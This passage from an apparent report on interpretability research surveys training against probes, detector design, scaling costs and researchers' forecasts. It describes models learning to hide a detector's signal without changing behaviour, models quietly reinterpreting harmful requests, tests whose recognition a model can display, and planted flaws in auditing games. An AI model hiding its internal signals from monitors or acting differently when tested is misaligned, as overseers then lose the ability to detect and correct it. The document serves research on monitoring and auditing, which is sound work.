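A model trained on many mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate would get better at mathematics but also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks down each change that training makes to the model by the features it affects, so that developers could keep the mathematics and discard the pirate voice. Simply deleting the direction for pirate speech from each change doesn't work, because the model learns the habit another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that do work, though so far mostly for relatively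 simple behaviours.

The main benefit of intentional design would be a record of what each example taught the model, which could help developers predict how it will behave in new situations. Intentional design would also give interpretability researchers a practical way to measure progress, by checking whether their tools make training produce the intended result. It wouldn't necessarily make the finished model's parts easier to interpret.

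The best-documented example is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which deals with made-up facts. It trained probes to detect whether Gemma-3-12B had properly withdrawn or corrected a doubtful claim, then used the probes' outputs to reward the model. This cost about a ninetieth as much as using a larger model with web search. The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims and did as well as before on standard benchmarks.

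Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and kept the best. So most of the gain depends on extra computation every time someone uses the model, and benchmark scores don't account for that computation.

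### Keeping some detectors out of training

Training a model against an internal detector can teach it to hide the signal without changing the behaviour. Developers therefore shouldn't treat the lack of a warning from a detector as evidence of safety if they used that detector in training. They need separate detectors that they use only for testing, and they should retest all of their detectors after each round of training.

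Goodfire suggests using faster tools, such as SAEs, during training and saving slower ones, such as activation oracles and research agents, for a thorough examination before release. It acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts may fail together.

Training a model against probes doesn't always teach it to hide what they detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters while repeatedly updating the probes. The models became less harmful or more honest while keeping at least 95 per cent of their general performance, and a newly trained probe could still detect the relevant property. But the models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. One answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas.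 The researchers could see this because they knew which behaviour to test. If a tendency appears only in situations that nobody has tried, a detector kept out of training may be the only warning.

### Money, people and open models

Investors put $150 million into Goodfire in February 2026, but public money could matter more for work that doesn't lead to a product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government fund such research through grants, prizes and tax credits, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI. That preference would give every seller a reason to invest in interpretability. It would also require the government to rank systems by how interpretable they are, and the memo acknowledges that such a ranking is hard to define at present.

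With more money, the field can buy computing time and agents sooner than it can train people to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. Goodfire's researchers wrote their own judgement into Silico's instructions, and users call this its most valuable quality. A shortage of experienced people may therefore limit progress even if agents do most of the work.

Open models give those people large models to study, and Balsam thinks the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. But a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so a researcher needs several of the largest AI chips just to load it. Governments might also restrict open release. Balsam considers it beneficial on balance, even though he regards capable open models as potential cyber weapons, but a government could weigh the risks differently.

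### Bigger models, replaced sooner

Growth in model size is a smaller problem for labelling than for tracing. Patel and colleagues spent about a tenth of a cent to label each node. At that rate, labelling all 3.3 million neuron poles in Qwen3-32B would cost around $3,400, plus the cost of recording their activations. Labelling a model with a hundred times as many parts would cost around $340,000, which any frontier company could afford. Tracing is harder to scale because that model would have ten thousand times as many possible connections between parts.

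Frequent model releases can make an analysis out of date before it is finished, even if money is plentiful. If a full analysis takes nine months and a company replaces its model every six, the analysis always describes a retired model. If AI agents cut the work to one month, the analysis would cover the current model for five months out of six. Research now often lags much further behind. For example, Patel and colleagues published a study in August 2026 that used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024 for which ready-made transcoders exist.

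Models that keep learning after release would be harder still. Balsam says monitoring could be enough only if a model's weights stay fixed. If they keep changing, he thinks developers will have to rely on controlling the training process.

### Reasoning without words, and longer runs

Today's models can write out intermediate steps as text, with each step passing through a token. One of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens can carry at most about 16 bits of information, whereas a list of 1,600 activations from GPT-2 XL, stored at 16 bits each, can carry up to 25,600. A model that passed its activations directly to the next step could transmit far more information, but people couldn't read it as they read text.

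Tracing would suffer most. In one of Anthropic's better attribution graphs, researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt. If a model ran five such rounds of computation without writing anything, and the losses multiplied, they could trace only about 8 per cent. Probes and activation verbalisers might be less affected, although they would be harder to check without written reasoning. It is unclear how widely developers will adopt such designs. Barez and colleagues list transferring current methods to networks other than transformers as an open problem.

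Long agent runs are hard to interpret even when the model reasons in words. Researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of a small change inside the network. This method fails between steps because the software picks one token and discards the other candidates, so a small change either has no effect or sends the run in a new direction. Goodfire expects long runs to require a qualitatively different approach, partly because there is so much material to interpret.

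Agents could at least help decide where to look. Patel and colleagues had language models annotate 1,000 graphs and choose 10 for human review. They found two of the 10 interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the text mentioned water, and the model being studied went on to name a river. They did not check how many interesting graphs the language models had passed over.

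### Results that outsiders can't repeat

Companies that keep their weights private may have the best-studied models, but other researchers have to take much of the evidence on trust. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on open models and published the code, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat them. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this result, because only Anthropic has the early version.

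The Federation of American Scientists proposes research agreements under which companies, interpretability groups and government laboratories would look for weaknesses together. It also mentions requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. Disclosure would show which tools a company used, but outsiders would still need access to the model to learn whether those tools worked.

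### Signs to look for by 2030

These forces affect different levels of understanding, so more than one could turn out to be decisive.

| Force | Level it affects most | Sign that it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents doing the research | Tracing outputs | Agents explain circuits in current frontier models, and the explanations survive deliberate attempts to mislead them |
| Too few reliable checks | Labelling parts | Agents produce many more labels, but blind human reviews find the same share of errors |
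| Shaping models during training | Predicting behaviour | A frontier developer publishes predictions of what new training will teach, and outside tests confirm them |
| Funding, staff and open models | Predicting behaviour | University groups test companies' predictions within months on open models of similar size |
| Larger models and faster releases | Tracing outputs | New circuit research still uses small models that are at least two years old |
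| Reasoning in activations | Tracing outputs | Leading models no longer write out their reasoning, and traces stop after a few steps |
| Long agent runs | Predicting behaviour | Investigators still explain agents' failures from transcripts and logs alone |
| Closed weights | Showing absence | Safety cases cite internal scans that no outsider has repeated |
| Training against detectors | Showing absence | Detectors kept out of training find problems that the others no longer report |

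If agents could produce accurate traces using few resources, several of the delays would shrink, because tracing could keep up with faster releases and cover more of a long run. Outsiders would still lack access to closed models, and researchers still wouldn't know what a faster search had missed.

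## What do researchers forecast, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He meant the "brain scan" that Anthropic is working towards, which would provide much less than full transparency. He assumed that the field would stay on its current course.

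His main reason was the speed of recent progress. He wrote that by 2025 researchers could trace a model's steps and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He was also encouraged by the auditing game in which some teams used interpretability tools to find a planted flaw.

He was less confident that the scan would come in time. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before the scan. He argued that controls on chip exports could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. If the systems arrived that early, even two extra years would leave the scan at least a year late.

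Anthropic would benefit if people believed this forecast. It sells models that a working scan would make easier to trust, and Amodei said the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He was also asking governments for export controls and other companies for more research, and both requests are more persuasive if people think success is achievable but needs time.

The Federation of American Scientists broadened Amodei's forecast when it wrote that AI companies project it could take 5 to 10 years "to reliably understand model internals". It cited only Amodei, one executive, whose bet was about diagnosing problems in models rather than understanding them.

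### What happened to the 2027 goal

Amodei's essay also said that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which could mean the start or the end of that year. This isn't a forecast, because companies sometimes set goals that they expect to miss. Amodei himself bet on something similar arriving at least three years later.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a more modest goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets (archived in *Previous goals*, 2026). The goal was for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to the company's alignment assessments (investigations of how a model tends to behave) by 1 October 2026. Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the assessments but only moderate confidence in this one, partly because using interpretability on a new frontier model might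 take longer than the time available before release.

This standard is much lower than the goal for 2027. If a model had 100 problems, a tool could meet the standard by finding one that behavioural tests had missed, but it would have to find more than 50 to detect most of them, as the 2027 goal requires.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal, which also covered other alignment work, while it reconsidered which goals would be most effective. Anthropic (2026) reports that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. But it didn't report whether this evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed, which was the point of the goal. It also acknowledged testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. No goal now on the roadmap sets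 a date for interpretability.

Another goal on the same roadmap had a much clearer test. Anthropic had promised an automated system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. In an equivalent test for interpretability, two teams would study the same unreleased model, with only one team allowed to look inside it, and the confirmed problems each team found would be compared.

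The public evidence shows some progress towards the modest goal, but little towards the 2027 goal. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, they learned something that its answers alone hadn't shown. However, internal tools helped only a little on some of AuditBench's models, and not at all in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic also couldn't show that its tools had found most of a model's real problems without a count of them. It therefore looks very unlikely to meet the 2027 goal by January of that year, and unlikely to meet it by December unless it has much stronger tools than it has published.

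In 2025, Amodei described AI progress as a bus that people could steer but not stop. He now wants more time for safety work in general. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to make models more capable at a slower pace so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he listed interpretability among the areas that would benefit, and that he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The newspaper also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. This is consistent with his bet, since he had always feared that interpretability would come too late.

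### Why Nanda and Google DeepMind changed course

Neel Nanda has lowered his expectations more openly. In an interview that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in September 2025, he said he had entered the field four or five years earlier thinking researchers could plausibly learn what every neuron does and how the neurons fit together. He knew the attempt might well fail, but thought success would matter enough to justify trying. He now sees no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give robust guarantees about it.

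Nanda still thinks the field deserves investment. He has gone from seeing a "low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to a "high chance this is a medium big deal". In one success he cites, researchers extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. They taught these concepts to grandmasters, including former world champions, using positions that AlphaZero could solve and the grandmasters couldn't. He knows of no other case in which people have learned superhuman knowledge from a model's internals, and he thinks chess was easier than most subjects would be.

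Nanda's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that in five or ten years people might understand AI models roughly as they now understand human biology and psychology, well enough to make better guesses about what a model will do but not to predict it exactly. Nanda called this a great summary. His forecast covers the same years as Amodei's bet, and the two are closer than they seem, because doctors diagnose many diseases without a complete theory of the body. A useful scan could therefore exist even if Nanda is right. He and Amodei would disagree if "reliable" meant that a scan that found no problems was enough to trust a very capable model.

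In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering. Even near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while very incomplete understanding had already produced useful results. Safety problems that had once been hypothetical were also appearing in real models, where researchers could study them directly. The team thought AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) might arrive fairly soon. In that case, the team expected the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, which would make work on current models more valuable.

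The team doesn't rule out that a more ambitious programme would succeed with more time and money. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should pursue it. Their argument is about what one more researcher should work on, given that curiosity already draws many people to basic science. Their employer can apply practical results to its own models, which gives it a reason to favour such work.

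A reader objected that nobody could have foreseen the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who consider only plans likely to work within ten years will miss such discoveries. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right, because a field can depend on rare breakthroughs even if most useful work is incremental. However, a breakthrough in 2045 would come too late to help with decisions about AI in 2030.

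### Gao's long shot

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He concedes that it "might not even be possible", but thinks the possible benefits are large enough to justify trying. He also expects a lot more progress in the next few years, perhaps including an interpretable GPT-1. Kimi K2 has more than 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-1, so even this success would leave researchers a long way from understanding a frontier model. Gao stresses that his views are not necessarily those of OpenAI's interpretability team. His own research on sparse models is part of the approach he defends.

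He gives no odds, but invented numbers can show how the argument depends on both the chance of success and the value of the result. Suppose the pragmatic approach has an 80 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth 10 units, for an expected benefit of 8. If full understanding would be worth 100, an ambitious programme with an 8 per cent chance of success has the same expected benefit. With a 2 per cent chance, its expected benefit is only a quarter as large. Someone who agrees with Nanda about the chances could still side with Gao by valuing full understanding more highly.

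Useful results also have to come in time. A supporter of Gao's position suggested calling an approach promising if it could produce them after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years after Gao's essay is the end of 2035, the last year of Amodei's range.

### Optimism at Goodfire

The most hopeful forecasts come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can record every number inside them and repeat any experiment. It also points to orderly structure in very different models. For example, researchers have recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. The field is also young and small. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people work in it full-time, so a modest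 increase in staff could make a large difference.

These are good reasons to expect progress, but ARC's researchers can see all 432 parameters of one AlgZoo model and still can't explain its accuracy. Biology may also be a less encouraging comparison than Goodfire suggests, because biologists still only partly understand organisms they have studied for far longer than a decade. Goodfire accepts that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

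Nick Cammarata, who now works there, had left interpretability research feeling pessimistic. In October 2026, he reversed his forecast and wrote that the problem might be far more tractable than people had assumed, "possibly in the near term". He called this highly speculative and gave no date.

Cammarata also reports that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If this holds, growth in model size over the next decade would make labelling easier. Others could test the claim on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. They would label neurons in each model by the same method, then have judges who didn't know the model's size score the labels on new text. If labels in the larger models didn't score better, Cammarata would lose one of his main reasons for optimism.

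### Dark matter and the weather

Chris Olah founded much of the interpretability research programme at Anthropic, so his doubts carry some weight. In 2024 he raised the possibility that much of a network is unobservable "dark matter", but he didn't predict that the research would fail.

The difficulty is clearest with very rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a trillion, and researchers record a model's activations on 10 billion tokens. They have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the feature even once, and no method can learn a feature's direction from activations that don't include it. But if the model's users generate a trillion tokens a day, the feature will be active about once a day. Researchers might still find it by examining the weights or by guessing what text would activate it. More computing power would also help by letting them record more tokens, but they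 would need about 3 trillion for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this feature, and ten times as many for one ten times rarer.

Other sceptics doubt the whole approach. The Federation of American Scientists cites Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott (2025) as critics of the field. They argue that complex systems are hard to explain through their parts, because their behaviour comes from huge numbers of interactions, most of them weak. A list of the parts leaves out those interactions, and an account that included them all would be too long to use. Weather forecasters, for instance, work with pressure, temperature and fronts rather than individual molecules of air.

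This argument is stronger because a trillion-parameter model holds about a million times as much data as a 500-page book, so even a book about the model would have to be an extreme summary. Some networks can be summarized that briefly, including the one that does clock arithmetic, but that network does only one thing. If most of a language model consists of separate facts, exceptions and partly learned patterns, even better tools won't find a short formula to replace them.

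Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside models, but they would start with patterns across many activations that correspond to something like honesty, and turn to lower-level details only where necessary. Hendrycks helped develop methods of this kind, so he has a stake in the argument too.

Some results so far favour the sceptics, since probes and directions computed from pairs of prompts have matched or beaten SAE features on some tasks. But Anthropic's researchers found the Texas step in the Dallas example by tracing smaller parts, and a broad direction for "geography" wouldn't have revealed it. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against complete explanations built from parts, but a weaker one against explanations of particular steps.

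### How earlier hopes turned out

The most ambitious hopes from 2022 to 2024 haven't come true. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* expressed the hope of listing all of a model's features. Nobody has produced a complete list, despite the huge dictionaries of features built in 2024.

Google DeepMind's team took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they might make any activation readable, which would have made much of the field's work easier. SAEs passed the first test by continuing to work when researchers applied them to frontier models. But the team felt that in the first six months it had learned little about whether its larger hope was justified. It later reported that its prediction that SAE features would beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data was largely wrong. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

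Pessimists have also been wrong. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional view was that nobody could understand the inside of a neural network. Researchers have since explained several small networks in detail and changed large models' answers by editing intermediate steps. If Cammarata's audit holds up, many researchers also gave up on single neurons too soon, at least in newer models.

Hendrycks has a better record. He left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because he doubted the approach, and he later said that DeepMind's change of course had been entirely foreseeable. He was right that reverse engineering would disappoint its supporters, but DeepMind's team gave up only one aim and still sees useful work in studying models' internals.

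People were also poor at predicting which tools would matter. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, which he called simple and boring. Probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability and need no theory of how a network's parts fit together. Anthropic's work has shifted from mapping models' mechanisms towards using its methods to investigate how real models think and behave. Forecasts that depend on one favoured method, whether dictionaries in 2024 or neurons in 2026, therefore deserve less confidence than forecasts of what the field will achieve by whatever method.

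### What each camp expects by the mid-2030s

None of the people discussed here has made a forecast for 2035 that others could easily score. The terms "strongly", "medium" and "near term" aren't probabilities. To make a forecast scorable, a researcher would name the models and the kinds of problem, set a detection rate and a limit on false alarms, and appoint a judge with no stake in the result.

The table below restates their views as predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The optimists are Amodei, Goodfire and Cammarata, the pragmatists are Nanda's team, and the sceptics are Hendrycks and Hiscott. Gao isn't in the table because he argues that full understanding is worth attempting but doesn't predict that anyone will achieve it by 2035. Entries marked "inferred" go beyond what these people have written, and everything in the last column is an inference.

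| Level | Camp | Expectation for a frontier model in 2035 | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts | Optimists | Most parts have short, accurate labels (inferred) | In blind tests on new text, most labels miss part of what activates the neuron or feature |
| Labelling parts | Pragmatists | Important concepts have good labels, but a long tail remains unexplained (inferred) | Researchers explain nearly all of the tail, or labels for important concepts keep failing |
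| Labelling parts | Sceptics | Labels are plentiful but explain little (inferred) | People with the labels predict behaviour much better than people without them |
| Tracing outputs | Optimists | Software traces most answers automatically (inferred) | Traces still give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts |
| Tracing outputs | Pragmatists | Researchers trace selected behaviours when simpler methods fail (inferred) | Tracing becomes routine for long agent runs, or never improves on simpler methods |
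| Tracing outputs | Sceptics | Traces work for narrow prompts and fail when the prompts vary (inferred) | Traces from a frontier model hold across varied prompts under strict causal tests |
| Predicting behaviour | Optimists | A scan reliably diagnoses problems (stated by Amodei) | Scans miss most of the serious problems that people later confirm |
| Predicting behaviour | Pragmatists | Predictions are useful but fallible, as in biology and psychology (Wiblin's summary, which Nanda endorsed) | Internal methods add nothing to outside testing, or make almost no mistakes |
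| Predicting behaviour | Sceptics | The best predictions come from large-scale patterns, not small parts (inferred) | Explanations built from parts predict new behaviour better |
| Showing absence | Optimists | Developers may be able to block all jailbreaks systematically (Amodei raised this as a possibility) | Attackers keep finding jailbreaks in models whose developers had used internal methods to rule them out |
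| Showing absence | Pragmatists | Neither interpretability nor anything else can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive (stated by Nanda) | Someone proves a tight limit on deceptive behaviour, and outside experts can't break the proof |
| Showing absence | Sceptics | No explanation built from parts is complete enough (inferred) | Such an explanation supports a proof that a dangerous behaviour is absent |
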